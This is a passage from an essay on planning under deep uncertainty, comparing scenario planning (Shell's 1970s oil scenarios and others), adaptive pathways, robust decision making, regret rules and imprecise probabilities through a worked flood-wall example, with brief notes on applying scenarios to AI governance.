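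The group ranks the remaining forces by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. Suppose the top two are the speed of sea-level rise and whether the town grows or shrinks. The group puts one on each axis of a two-by-two grid, which gives four combinations. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, say this grid was never central at Shell, though many people think of it as Shell's method. Both had worked for Shell, and they interviewed almost every surviving member of its scenario operation. Schwartz promoted the grid later, at the consultancy Global Business Network.

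The group writes a narrative explaining how each combination comes about. In the story with a fast rise and a shrinking town, insurers stop covering the seafront in year 8, families move away and tax revenue falls. When the gauges show a fast rise in year 20, the council can't borrow the 50 it needs. In the story with a fast rise and a growing town, the council has the money, but developers have built houses on land the builders need for their machinery. The causes matter because a single variable never moves alone in the real world, as Futurescreening (2015) puts it in a summary of research on Wack's papers. In the first story, the rising sea is part of the reason the town shrinks, although the grid treats the two as separate.

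The authority can now test its options. Van der Heijden compares this to a wind tunnel, in which a designer tries a model aircraft in different conditions, alters it and tries again. On the original figures, the high wall costs 100 in all four stories. The low wall costs 60 in the two with a slow rise, but 260 in the two with a fast rise, because the council can't raise it. So the authority puts 50 into a fund reserved for the wall, to be returned if the council doesn't need it, and bans building on the strip of land behind. The low wall then costs 110 when the rise is fast, which is the figure used in the tree.

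Schoemaker and Phadnis describe how a chemical producer they call Alchemy tested its supply chain plans against four scenarios around 2011. By mid-2014, the company had made good progress on the initiatives that worked in most of the scenarios and was suspending those that suited only one.

Finally, the group chooses signposts. For the authority, these might include the sea level, the number of insured homes and the council's tax revenue. Schoemaker and Phadnis think the most valuable signals are sometimes those that fit none of the stories, because they suggest that the stories need rewriting. They note that Shell's planners, like many others, failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989.

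A Bayesian planner could and should add the council's finances and the missing land to the decision tree. The scenario planner claims that somebody has to think of them first, and that writing stories is a good way to do it. But the stories don't settle which wall to build. With the fund and the strip of land in place, the low wall costs 10 more than the high wall if the rise is fast and 40 less if it is slow. To choose a wall, the authority has to weigh the possible extra cost against the possible saving, and most scenario planners decline to supply the probabilities. Van der Heijden calls probabilities for unique events arbitrary and meaningless.

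### Shell before the oil shock

Wack came to distrust simple grids from experience. Around 1970, he and his colleagues at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market. The four scenarios led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. The London office's first set, in 1971, described a future without surprises, one in which oil-producing governments took far more tax, one with low growth, and one in which coal and nuclear power displaced oil. Top managers couldn't think of anything to do with these scenarios. They were used to gambling $5 million or $50 million on a well, but geologists gave them ways to judge that kind of risk, whereas the scenarios only laid out the uncertainty.

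The planners then asked how much oil each exporting country had and how much revenue it could use. Iran's reserves would start to fall after about five years, so the planners expected it to seek higher prices instead of higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave the oil in the ground. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. Shell was planning for growth that depended on oil no country had good reason to supply, and the planners came to see a disruption as predetermined, though they couldn't say when it would happen.

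In September 1972, Shell's planners showed top managers six scenarios in two families. In one family, an oil supply crisis came in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The other showed what would have to happen to avoid the crisis. The most useful scenario in the second family was called "three miracles", and it supports Kahn's point about unrealistic stories. First, explorers would have to find enough oil in every region at once. Shell's staff put the chance at 30% for each region, so if the regions were independent, the chance of success in just four of them would be less than 1%. Second, exporters would have to pump all the oil that consumers wanted. Third, there could be no war, accident or surge in demand while the world had no spare capacity. Although the planners avoided attaching probabilities to their scenarios, they used the exploration estimates to discredit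 this one.

The presentation persuaded top managers to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But over the following months, Wack found that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. In 1973, the planners made the disruption their central expectation. They also ran simulations in which the shock came before, during or after an ordinary downturn, which led Shell to prepare for a deeper slump than it would otherwise have expected. War broke out in the Middle East that October, and an oil embargo followed.

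Sources disagree about how much credit the scenarios deserve. *Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to Wack's article says that they had prepared Shell's management for the crisis, though not for its timing. Wack says that Shell adjusted faster because it decentralised its decisions further, as the scenarios had recommended, but he admits that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts. Schoemaker and Phadnis say that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners had written them without involving enough top leaders. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s too, and the scenario operation nearly shut down at least three times. The magazine *strategy+business* considers Shell typical, since most companies that write scenarios struggle to base decisions on them.

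Most of these witnesses had worked for Shell or had a professional interest in scenarios, and we can't observe how Shell would have done without scenario planning. There is good evidence that the planners understood why the market would turn, though they expected the crisis two years later than it happened and thought it would come from a price negotiation. The evidence that managers changed course beforehand is weaker. The most plausible benefit came after the shock, when managers across a decentralised company already shared an explanation of what was happening.

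A similar delay occurred at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005, its director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the center linked NASA with commercial and international partners. Chermack and colleagues report in an insider's study that many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and that they replaced the scenarios with their own at a retreat in 2006. But the rejected idea gained acceptance over time and led to new alliances.

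### End states and sequences

A grid leaves out the order of events. The town may shrink before the gauges read "fast", leaving the council unable to pay to raise the wall. Or the council may raise the wall in year 20 and the town may shrink in year 25, leaving fewer residents to repay the debt. Both sequences end in the same cell of the grid, but the council needs a reserve fund for the first and perhaps a different loan for the second.

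The narratives are supposed to give the order of events, and for Kahn they also marked the points at which someone could still change the outcome. But a story follows one path, and unless its writer marks those points, a reader can't tell when the authority should reconsider. Many exercises don't get as far as marking them. Van der Heijden says scenario workshops often end without answering the question "So what?" Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies, most of which gave little detail on how their climate scenarios had informed strategy.

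Scenarios also become outdated. Wilkinson and Kupers report that people cling to familiar ones, and that Shell, which used to write new sets at regular intervals, now updates or discards them as needed. An organisation that has set neither a date nor a signal for revising its scenarios relies on its managers to notice when they no longer fit, even though the case for scenarios began with the claim that managers are bad at noticing such things.

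Planners can draw the scenarios as branches. Wack's 1973 diagram showed them as a river that ran from the calm of the traditional business through rapids to a new habitat. Shell's planners had closed off some of the 1972 branches because of what had happened since. For example, low growth no longer looked plausible once the industrial economies were booming. They also added two "phantom" channels, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret preparing too early. A new facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 years to pay off.

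Working backwards, sometimes called backcasting, is another way to date the events in a scenario. The planner starts from an end state and asks what must have happened before it. For the wall to be higher by year 25, the authority might need a contract by year 22, the money by year 20, and a ban on building behind the wall from the start. This gives the planner the latest date for each step, but not the likelihood of the whole sequence. The three-miracles scenario used the same reasoning. Meeting the oil demand forecast for 1985 would have required Saudi Arabia alone to produce 24 million barrels a day.

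Planners can also combine scenarios with the real options methods used for staged investments. Smit and Moraitis, whose work Chermack and colleagues summarise, combine the two with game theory and apply the result to an airport that can expand in stages. Their approach gives the planner a figure for the value of waiting, which scenarios alone can't provide.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) proposes having a computer generate the sequences. It uses methods from automated planning, where a "plan" is a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It drops the goal and accepts any series up to a fixed number of events, so each plan is a possible history of the world rather than a course of action for the organisation. The analyst specifies which events can happen, what must be true before each one, and rules that hold throughout. In a simplified version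 of the Shell case, an embargo can continue only while the exporters' cartel is united, so the program rejects any history in which the cartel splits and the embargo stays in force.

They tested the program on conflicts among six countries, starting from relationships as of 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events. It produced eight scenarios, with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. These included all three wars that broke out among them by the start of 2026. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The results are encouraging, but tests done after the events can't show that analysts in 2021 would have put the right countries and kinds of event into the model.

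Polyscene also tracks the order of events but not time, counting each event as one step whether it takes a day or a decade. It treats two histories as different scenarios only if the drivers the analyst has chosen end up in different states. The two histories of the shrinking town would count as one scenario unless the analyst also made the raising of the wall a driver. The clearest gain is in revision, because an analyst can rerun the program whenever conditions change, while a workshop is too much work to repeat each time, though somebody still has to notice when the list of possible events needs a new entry.

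### Scenarios for AI strategy

Convergence Analysis, a research group, has proposed scenario planning for people who work on the governance of AI and its most extreme risks. It argues that forecasting has failed them. In one tournament, AI specialists and skilled forecasters debated for months without converging on the risk of human extinction. The group would have planners choose "strategic parameters", such as how soon very capable AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, and combine them into scenarios. They would then judge each strategy against "threat models", which describe routes to an existential catastrophe, and "theories of victory", which describe ways to avoid one. Combining the parameters matters because an early arrival might be welcome if safety is easy and disastrous if it isn't. Three values for each of two parameters give nine scenarios, which people can work through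 one at a time. The group also cites a study with 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations, which its researchers reduced to four scenarios by grouping experts' forecasts, so the method again depends on the forecasts it was meant to supplement. Most of these four scenarios, like the nine above, are end states, and the group doesn't specify signals for changing strategy as events unfold. If no strategy works in every scenario, it would ask which scenarios are more likely.

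## The case for adaptive plans with signposts and triggers

After testing both walls against four scenarios, the flood authority must still choose one, and the council in year 20 must still decide whether to raise it. Adaptive planners think the authority can choose its first actions, and the signals for later ones, without agreeing on how likely a fast rise in sea level is. For example, people who will never agree about ice sheets may still agree to build foundations that can carry a higher wall. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that searching for predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems like climate change.

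### Assumption-based planning

Dewar's method starts from an existing plan. The planners list its assumptions and look for those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan depends heavily on them, and vulnerable, meaning events could overturn them. For each of these assumptions, they choose a signpost, a shaping action that makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action that prepares for its failure. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone with an unreliable car and a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour beforehand whether their car is free is a hedging action.

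The low wall depends on the council being able to find 50 in year 20. The reserve fund is a shaping action, and a store of temporary flood barriers would be a hedge.

The evidence that this prevents surprises is mostly anecdotal. In late 2000, for instance, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully considered one. The company was less surprised than it might have been, but not fully prepared.

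### Adaptive pathways

Assumption-based planning protects one plan and gives little guidance on the order of later actions. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) present a ten-step method that adds a map of the possible sequences.

The planners first set a numerical target for success, such as a town flooding no more than once a century. They then compare this target with what would happen in a range of futures if nobody did anything new. Third, they list possible actions.

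In the fourth step, they find each action's adaptation tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting the target, and estimate when those conditions will arrive. Haasnoot and colleagues call this date the action's "sell-by date". Suppose the low wall meets the target until the sea stands 24 centimetres above today's level. Its sell-by date is year 30 under a fast rise of 8 millimetres a year, and year 60 under a slow rise of 4 millimetres a year. A new climate forecast would change these dates, but the authority wouldn't have to study the wall again, because its tipping point would still be 24 centimetres.

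The dates need only be roughly right, which helps because estimates of them can change. Haasnoot and colleagues first estimated that the current policy for a Dutch lake that stores fresh water would last about 30 years, but newer model results suggested about 50.

The fifth step joins the actions into pathways, with a new action starting when the one before it stops working. The planners draw the pathways as a metro map, where each action is a line, a tipping point is a terminus, and transfer stations mark where they can switch to another action. The town's map would have one line for the high wall and another for the low wall, with transfers from the low wall to a raised wall or to moving the homes inland. The planners remove sequences that make no sense, such as starting with a large project that may be unnecessary and could just as well come later.

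The sixth step is to choose two to four preferred pathways, each suited to a different outlook. The treasurer may want to borrow as late as possible, while conservationists may prefer moving homes to raising the wall. If their pathways begin with the same action, they can agree on it and leave the rest of the argument until the pathways diverge.

In the seventh step, the planners add the signposts and triggers, along with actions to keep each pathway open or bring it back on course. In the eighth, they write the plan, which sets out what to do now and what can wait. The authority would build the low wall on strong foundations, start the fund, ban building on the strip behind the wall and install the gauges. In the last two steps, the planners carry out these first actions and monitor the signposts, taking further action only when a trigger is reached.

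Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge that the map has limits. It is clearest when planners have one main goal. Policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when an action has failed. The map also doesn't show which route is best, so planners need a separate scorecard of costs and side effects.

### Lead time and the choice of signpost

Suppose the council needs ten years to find the money, agree on a design and raise the wall. If the sea rises fast, the low wall would fail in year 30, so the council has to decide by year 20, as in the decision tree. By then, the sea will have risen 16 centimetres if the rise is fast and 8 if it is slow. A trigger of 12 centimetres is halfway between the two and only half the rise the wall can withstand.

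A longer lead time forces an earlier decision, based on a less reliable signal. If the council needed 15 years, it would have to decide in year 15, when the two possible sea levels would be only 6 centimetres apart instead of 8. Suppose the gauge readings follow a bell curve around the true level, with enough scatter that they indicate the right future 80% of the time in year 20. With the same scatter and a trigger halfway between the two levels, they would be right only about 74% of the time in year 15. At that accuracy, an authority that puts the chance of a fast rise at 40% should build the high wall. Slow planning procedures can therefore make an extendable wall a poor choice, even if it costs no more to build.

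The council can spread its response over more than one trigger. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes weak signals that a tipping point may be approaching from strong signals that it probably is. If a weak signal appeared in year 12, the council could design the higher section then, which costs far less than building it and shortens the remaining lead time.

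They also distinguish signposts that track performance, such as flood damage, from those that track the environment, such as sea level. Flood damage is more likely to persuade a council to act, but it depends on many things besides sea level and usually shows a change later than sea level does. Serious floods are also rare and vary so much by chance that a trend may take decades to detect. An authority can track both flood damage and sea level, and it can also count small floods, which happen often enough to give some warning of large ones.

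*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* proposes four criteria for signposts: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. The town's gauges fall short on completeness because they don't show whether the council can still pay for the work.

### The regret table

The authority now knows when it would have to raise the low wall, but it hasn't yet decided whether to build it. It could decide without a probability by comparing the plans' regrets. A plan's regret in a given future is its cost in that future minus the cost of the best plan for that future.

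| | Slow rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | Cost 100, regret 40 | Cost 100, regret 0 | 40 |
| Low wall, raised if the rise is fast | Cost 60, regret 0 | Cost 110, regret 10 | 10 |

Savage's rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is the low wall. The high wall is the better choice under Wald's rule, which compares worst-case costs, because 100 is less than 110. An authority that leaves out probabilities still has to choose a rule, and that choice can determine which wall it builds.

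The table also omits the most expensive outcome, because its second row assumes that the council will always recognise a fast rise. If the council misses the signal, the low wall costs 260, which is 160 more than the high wall would have cost. If a false alarm leads the council to raise the wall when the rise is slow, it pays 110, a regret of 50. With these two outcomes in the table, the low wall's largest regret is 160, and the high wall is the better choice under Savage's rule.

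That may undervalue the low wall, because it ignores how often the gauges are wrong. If they are right 80% of the time, the low wall costs 70 on average when the rise is slow and 140 when it is fast. Its average regrets are 10 and 40, so its largest regret equals the high wall's. More accurate gauges would favour the low wall, and less accurate ones the high wall. This calculation uses a probability, but the authority can estimate it by testing its gauges against past records, without any view on how likely a fast rise is.

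### Robust decision making

A planner drawing up a table by hand can overlook cases where a signal is missed. Robust decision making, the method that Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, uses a computer to search for such failures. The idea grew out of an argument there about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models gave insight instead of predictions, and the sceptics asked what that was worth. Bankes later argued that a model too uncertain to predict events can still be useful if people run it many times to see what follows from different assumptions, an approach he called exploratory modelling.

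The parties to the decision first agree on which goals, actions, and uncertainties to include, and on a model that links them. They don't have to agree on how likely anything is. A computer then runs a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, and a statistical program looks for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails.

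The authority might test the low-wall plan against 10,000 simulated futures that differ in the rate of sea-level rise, storm strength, the council's finances and construction time. Suppose the plan fails in 1,500 of them, and in most of these the sea rises by more than 7 millimetres a year and construction takes more than 12 years. The authority can then amend the plan, perhaps by buying land and preparing designs now, or by lowering the trigger. It then tests the new plan against the same futures and looks for the next weakness.

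The description of the failures serves as a scenario, but its two axes come from how the plan fails rather than from discussion in a workshop. The analysts chose which futures to run, so 1,500 failures in 10,000 runs doesn't mean the plan has a 15% chance of failing. With more fast-rise futures, they would have found more failures.

In an early application, Lempert and a colleague asked whether governments should use carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, or both to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They chose 1,611 combinations of input values that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but produced emissions in the middle of this century that differed by up to a factor of ten. They compared the policies by their regret in each future. The combination of taxes and subsidies was robust under both Savage's rule and a rule that counts the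 futures in which a policy does well.

Planners can bring probabilities back at the end by asking what someone would have to believe to choose one plan over another. For the two walls, the break-even chance of a fast rise was about 43%. A group that can't agree on the probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 43%, and if not, its members at least know what they disagree about.

Other planners have a computer choose the whole contingent plan. Shavazipour and Stewart (2023), in *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making*, look for one first decision shared by all scenarios and a later decision for each way events may unfold. This has the same structure as multistage stochastic programming, but without probabilities. One way to find a solution is to minimise the largest shortfall from any goal in any scenario.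 The planner still has to weight each shortfall by importance, and a Bayesian may suspect that someone who gives a scenario little weight thinks it unlikely.

AI governance analysts have so far mostly relied on forecasts or small sets of scenarios, but there are proposals to use exploratory modelling. In one proposal, think tanks would share an open model that generates tens of thousands of futures, including some in which China blockades Taiwan and cuts off the supply of advanced chips. Each organisation would adapt the model to its own work, test its policies and prepare responses to events that would undermine them. One problem acknowledged in the proposal is that governments and companies may keep the most useful signposts secret until it is too late to prepare. Sharing a model could also lead many organisations to overlook the same thing. A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a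 tested model of how governments and AI companies respond to one another. Analysts can vary the numbers in a model and compare several models, but this can't reveal a mechanism that all the models leave out.

### False alarms and missed alarms

The authority could lower its trigger to catch more fast rises, but it would then raise the wall more often for nothing. With the same bell curve of gauge readings in year 20, the error rates are:

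| Trigger | Chance of missing a fast rise | Chance of a false alarm if the rise is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 10% | 34% |
| 12 cm | 20% | 20% |
| 14 cm | 34% | 10% |

A missed alarm costs the authority an extra 150, and a false alarm costs it an extra 50. On these figures, 12 centimetres is the best of the three triggers only if the chance of a fast rise is between about 19% and 32%. Above that range the authority should choose 10 centimetres, and below it 14. A Bayesian will therefore say that adaptive planners still rely on a probability, but hide it in their choice of trigger, where nobody can challenge it.

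Adaptive planners can reasonably reply that they don't have to say how likely each future is to calculate a trigger's two error rates, because each rate describes what would happen in one future. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) calculates both rates for every possible trigger, as the table does for three, and plots them together. If a wide range of triggers keeps both rates low, people with very different beliefs can accept the same trigger. That trigger still implies a probability, as the Bayesian argues, but the exact probability matters little to the decision.

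They tested this with a model of the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam in the Netherlands. The plan was to raise the dam if its yearly risk of failure reached 1 in 5,000. The average rate of sea-level rise over ten years was an excellent signpost for a faster rise, but it was almost useless for detecting stronger storms. The 20-year average of each year's highest water level could detect both, and a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 metres gave the lowest combined cost of the two kinds of error.

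The plan also allowed engineers to slim down the dam to make room for nature if the risk fell to 1 in 12,000. For this decision, no trigger on the same signpost kept both errors low. Adding readings from four neighbouring stations helped, though some risk of error remained. The calculation probably overstated the improvement because it ignored any correlation between the stations, and neighbouring stations often record the same storms.

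Raso and colleagues also reintroduce a probability when they add the expected cost of a missed alarm in one future to the expected cost of a false alarm in the other, without weighting either. The trigger with the lowest total is the one a Bayesian would choose if the two futures were equally likely. For the flood authority, that trigger would be 10 centimetres.

Where the errors overlap this much, the Bayesian is right that someone has to weigh them, but the choice depends on more than probability. Families behind the wall suffer most from a missed alarm, while taxpayers on higher ground bear much of the cost of a false one, so they may want different triggers even if they agree on the probabilities. Raso and colleagues accept that the choice is partly political, and suggest showing each group how every trigger would affect it before anyone settles on a value. If no trigger keeps both errors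 acceptably low and the authority can't find a better signpost, they recommend considering a plan that doesn't rely on one, which for the town would be the high wall.

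## Whether the branches can be given probabilities

The flood authority can find out how often its gauges give misleading readings by testing them against old records. It has no such records for how fast the sea will rise over the next 40 years, which depends partly on how much coal, oil and gas people burn. In 2001, climate scientists argued over whether experts should attach probabilities to such outcomes at all.

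### The emissions scenarios of 2000

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published a special report the year before with 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. The scenarios were based on six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC said that no scenario was the most likely and declined to give any of them a probability.

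The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that people must know how likely a large warming is before they can decide what to do about it. If experts don't provide probabilities, he argued, users will supply their own with less knowledge. Two of the scenario writers, Grübler and Nakicenovic, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, whereas emissions depend on what societies choose over a century that can be observed only once.

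Schneider's prediction came true almost at once. In July 2001, two climate scientists who wanted a probability distribution for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. Equal weights may look neutral, but they make the answer depend on how many stories someone happened to write. Two of the flood authority's four stories have a fast rise in sea level, so equal weights put the chance of a fast rise at 50%, and the authority should build the high wall. If someone in the group writes one more story with a slow rise, the chance drops to 40% and the low wall becomes the better choice, though nobody has learned anything about the sea.

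Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument is stronger when the reader of a scenario also makes some of the choices in it. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, explains why. A port manager can't influence other countries' climate policies, so she can treat them as uncertain events. A government deciding whether to cut emissions can't treat its own decision that way. If it assumed that strict policies were likely, found that the climate would then be safe and concluded that strict policies were unnecessary, it would contradict itself.

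The flood authority is in the same position as the port manager. It may even give less weight to the highest emissions, since visible damage could push governments to act before emissions get that high. *Global-Change Scenarios* allows this for people adapting to climate change, but not for those deciding how much to emit.

Even when planners are entitled to use a probability, it may be hard to find one. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014), who build scenarios themselves, doubt that anyone can say how likely strict climate policies are, and find it much easier to estimate what would follow if governments adopted them. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, add that people react to forecasts. If the authority announced a 40% chance of a fast rise, insurers might change what they do, even though the sea level would be unaffected. Dessai and Hulme see promise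 in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which say how likely an outcome is if a given scenario comes about. The authority would then have a separate chance of a fast rise for each emissions path, but it would still have to choose one wall to build for all of them.

In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith criticized the scenarios on different grounds. They argued that the more detail a storyline contains, the more likely it seems to most readers, and the harder they find it to imagine other routes to the same outcome. Yet every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a story about the town has six steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the ones before. The chance that all six happen is about 12%, but a reader who found each step reasonable could easily conclude that the story would probably come true. Scenario planners can fairly reply that they never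 offered the story as a forecast, but leaving out probabilities doesn't stop readers from forming their own, and the stories may lead them to overestimate.

### How much the wall decision needs to know

The authority can avoid much of this dispute by asking how precise its probability has to be. Call the chance of a fast rise p. With gauges that are right 80% of the time, the low wall costs 140 on average when the rise is fast and 70 when it is slow, as in the regret calculation, so its expected cost is:

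140p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + 70p

This equals the high wall's cost of 100 when p is 3/7, the break-even given earlier as about 43%. The formula applies when p is between 1/13 and 4/7. Below that range the council should never raise the wall, regardless of the gauge readings, and above it the council should always raise it. Neither exception affects the choice of wall, which depends only on whether p is above or below 3/7.

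Three officials who put p at 10%, 25% and 40% should all vote for the low wall, even though they disagree widely about the sea. If their estimates run from 35% to 55%, they will disagree about the wall as well, though the stakes are smaller than the argument might suggest. Choosing the high wall loses 5.5 if 35% is right, and choosing the low wall loses 8.5 if 55% is right.

They could also change the break-even point rather than try to persuade each other. With gauges that are right 90% of the time, the low wall would cost 65 + 60p, which would raise the break-even point to 58%. Everyone in the group would then prefer the low wall, as long as the better gauges cost less than 2 extra.

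*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposed this way of working to the IPCC. The group included people from both sides of the earlier dispute. Nakicenovic had opposed probabilities for emissions, while Michael Schlesinger had estimated a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The paper separates two uses of probability. Scientists can use it to state what they believe about the world, for instance that a sensitivity of 4.5°C is less likely than one of 2.5°C. Analysts can use it to report what a choice depends on, for instance that one policy beats another for anyone who thinks sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below. The figure of 3/7 is of the second kind, so an official can accept it without holding any view about the sea.

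Lempert and colleagues illustrate the idea with a study of how fast to cut emissions. A chart shows how high a probability someone would have to assign to severe climate damage and a highly variable climate before preferring another strategy to the study's robust one. The other uncertainties in the study made little difference to the choice. Smith and Stern (2011) likewise argue that governments can act rationally on climate change without probabilities good enough for an expected-utility calculation, by asking whether the known risks already give a strong case for acting now.

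Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many respects more subjective than forecasting first and then choosing. The analysts pick the models and the ranges, and whoever chooses a strategy also chooses which futures to remain exposed to. The approach also works best when only one or two probabilities matter. If the decision about the wall depended on five unknown probabilities, few officials could tell which side of the break-even point they were on.

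### Ellsberg's urn in two stages

Some officials may be unable to choose a side even with one probability. They might say p lies between 30% and 50%, and that any more exact figure would be invented. Imprecise probabilities represent a belief with a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. For this range, the expected cost of the low wall runs from 91 to 105, and the authority needs a rule for comparing it with the high wall's 100. A cautious rule judges each plan by its worst expected result within the range, so the authority would build the high wall. A more permissive rule accepts any plan that is best for at least one probability in the range, so the authority could build either wall.

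Daniel Ellsberg made the case for such beliefs in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion. When the prize is the same, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or green", which they know covers 60 balls, than on "red or green". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first makes sense only if blue is less likely than red, and the second only if blue is more likely. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case can make both choices without contradiction.

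A problem arises when the choice comes in two stages. Suppose an assistant draws a ball and announces whether it is green. If it is, the player wins $90. If it isn't, she must bet on red or blue, and wins $90 if she is right.

Before the draw, she compares two plans. If she plans to bet on red, she wins on red or green, and in the worst case the urn contains no green balls, so only 30 of the 90 balls win. If she plans to bet on blue, she wins on blue or green, which is 60 balls whatever the mix. So she plans to bet on blue. Then the assistant says "not green". In the worst case for blue, the urn contains no blue balls, and she can't win. In the worst case for red, there are 60 blue balls, and she still has one chance in three. She switches to red.

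She planned for this message and it told her nothing about the mix that she hadn't allowed for, yet she no longer wants to do what she planned. She lacks dynamic consistency, which means still preferring the planned choice when the time comes to make it. Hammond's argument leads us to expect this from people who depart from expected utility. Before the draw, the unknown mix didn't matter to a bet on blue, because green also won and every missing blue ball was an extra green one. Once she learned that the ball was not green, the bet could win only if the ball was blue, so her chance of winning depended on the mix.

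The flood authority avoids the problem because none of its options, at any decision point, gets cheaper as p rises. The worst case is therefore always the highest probability in its range, and the authority makes the same choices as a Bayesian who puts p at 50%. More generally, if every option gets worse or stays the same as the disputed probability rises, judging by the worst case won't make a planner reverse course later. Inconsistency becomes possible when a rise in that probability would help some options and hurt others.

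Economists and philosophers have suggested several repairs. One, from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), is a condition on her set of beliefs. The chance of hearing "not green" could be anything from a third to one, and so could the chance that the ball is red once she has heard it. The set must include every pairing of these two chances. In one pairing both are one, as if all 90 balls were red, and in another both are a third, as if only 10 were. With this larger set, she plans to bet on red from the start and keeps to it. But she has to give up the one fact she was sure of, that exactly 30 balls are red. The set also depends on what she expects to be told, so a different announcement could require a different set of beliefs about the same urn.

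She could instead stick to her plan and bet on blue, as McClennen would advise. She then keeps her beliefs, but when she places the bet she has to act against her own rule for judging bets. One person may manage this through willpower, but an authority usually can't, because a different council makes the later decision and has no obvious reason to prefer the old council's worst case to its own.

A player who expects to switch can take that into account from the start. She knows that she will bet on red if she hears "not green", so hearing the announcement is worth only $30 to her in the worst case. If she could choose "blue or green" before the announcement, she would be sure of 60 winning balls, worth $60 on average. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $30 not to hear it. She has kept her beliefs and predicted her own behaviour correctly, but Good's theorem that free information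 is never worth avoiding no longer holds for her.

*Can free evidence be bad?*, by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, treats this as a conflict between the attractive claims that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence before a decision and that a rational person may have imprecise beliefs. The urn shows that the loss can be real. If it contains 50 blue balls and 10 green ones, hearing the announcement and then betting on red wins with 40 balls out of 90, while betting on "blue or green" without hearing it wins with 60. If it contains 10 blue balls and 50 green ones, hearing the announcement helps, because she then wins with 80. Good's theorem holds for each mix separately, provided she bets in the way that suits that mix. But her cautious rule has her bet on red every time, so the evidence hurts her whenever there are more than 30 blue balls.

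Looking ahead seems to me the soundest of these repairs for planners who can't bind their successors, because it doesn't require them to pretend they know less than they do. But it may lead them to turn down a useful gauge because they don't trust how a cautious council would use its readings.

### A separate analysis for each scenario

Planners can also give probabilities to some branches and not to others. Stewart, French and Rios (2013), in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*, use scenarios for the large uncertainties that nobody can quantify, and carry out an ordinary decision analysis within each scenario. A full analysis with several goals usually needs a joint probability distribution of each plan's performance on all of them. Stewart and his colleagues think this demands too much of experts in most strategic decisions, but within a single scenario the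 experts may have enough experience to build a useful model.

French, Rios and Stewart (2011), in *Decision Analysis and Scenario Thinking for Nuclear Sustainability*, tried this on Britain's choice of how much nuclear power to build. They wrote six scenarios, some of which describe a society in which one group's values dominate. Britain is less likely to abandon nuclear power after an accident if people trust the regulators, and extremely likely to abandon it if egalitarian values dominate. A single probability of abandonment would have hidden this difference. But French and colleagues supplied the stakeholders' judgements themselves, so the results illustrate the method and are not a recommendation for Britain. They had also done most of the work before the Fukushima accident in 2011 and did not account for it.

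The flood authority could use scenarios for the town's economy and probabilities for the sea. Suppose it puts the chance of a fast rise in sea level at 40%, whether the town grows or shrinks. If the town grows, the council can afford to raise the low wall, which then has an expected cost of 98. If the town shrinks and there is no reserve fund, the council can't raise it, and the expected cost is 140. The high wall costs 100 in both scenarios. Without the fund, the low wall is therefore better only if the chance of the town shrinking is below about 5%. With the fund, the low wall has an expected cost of 98 in both scenarios, so the authority doesn't need a probability for the town's future.

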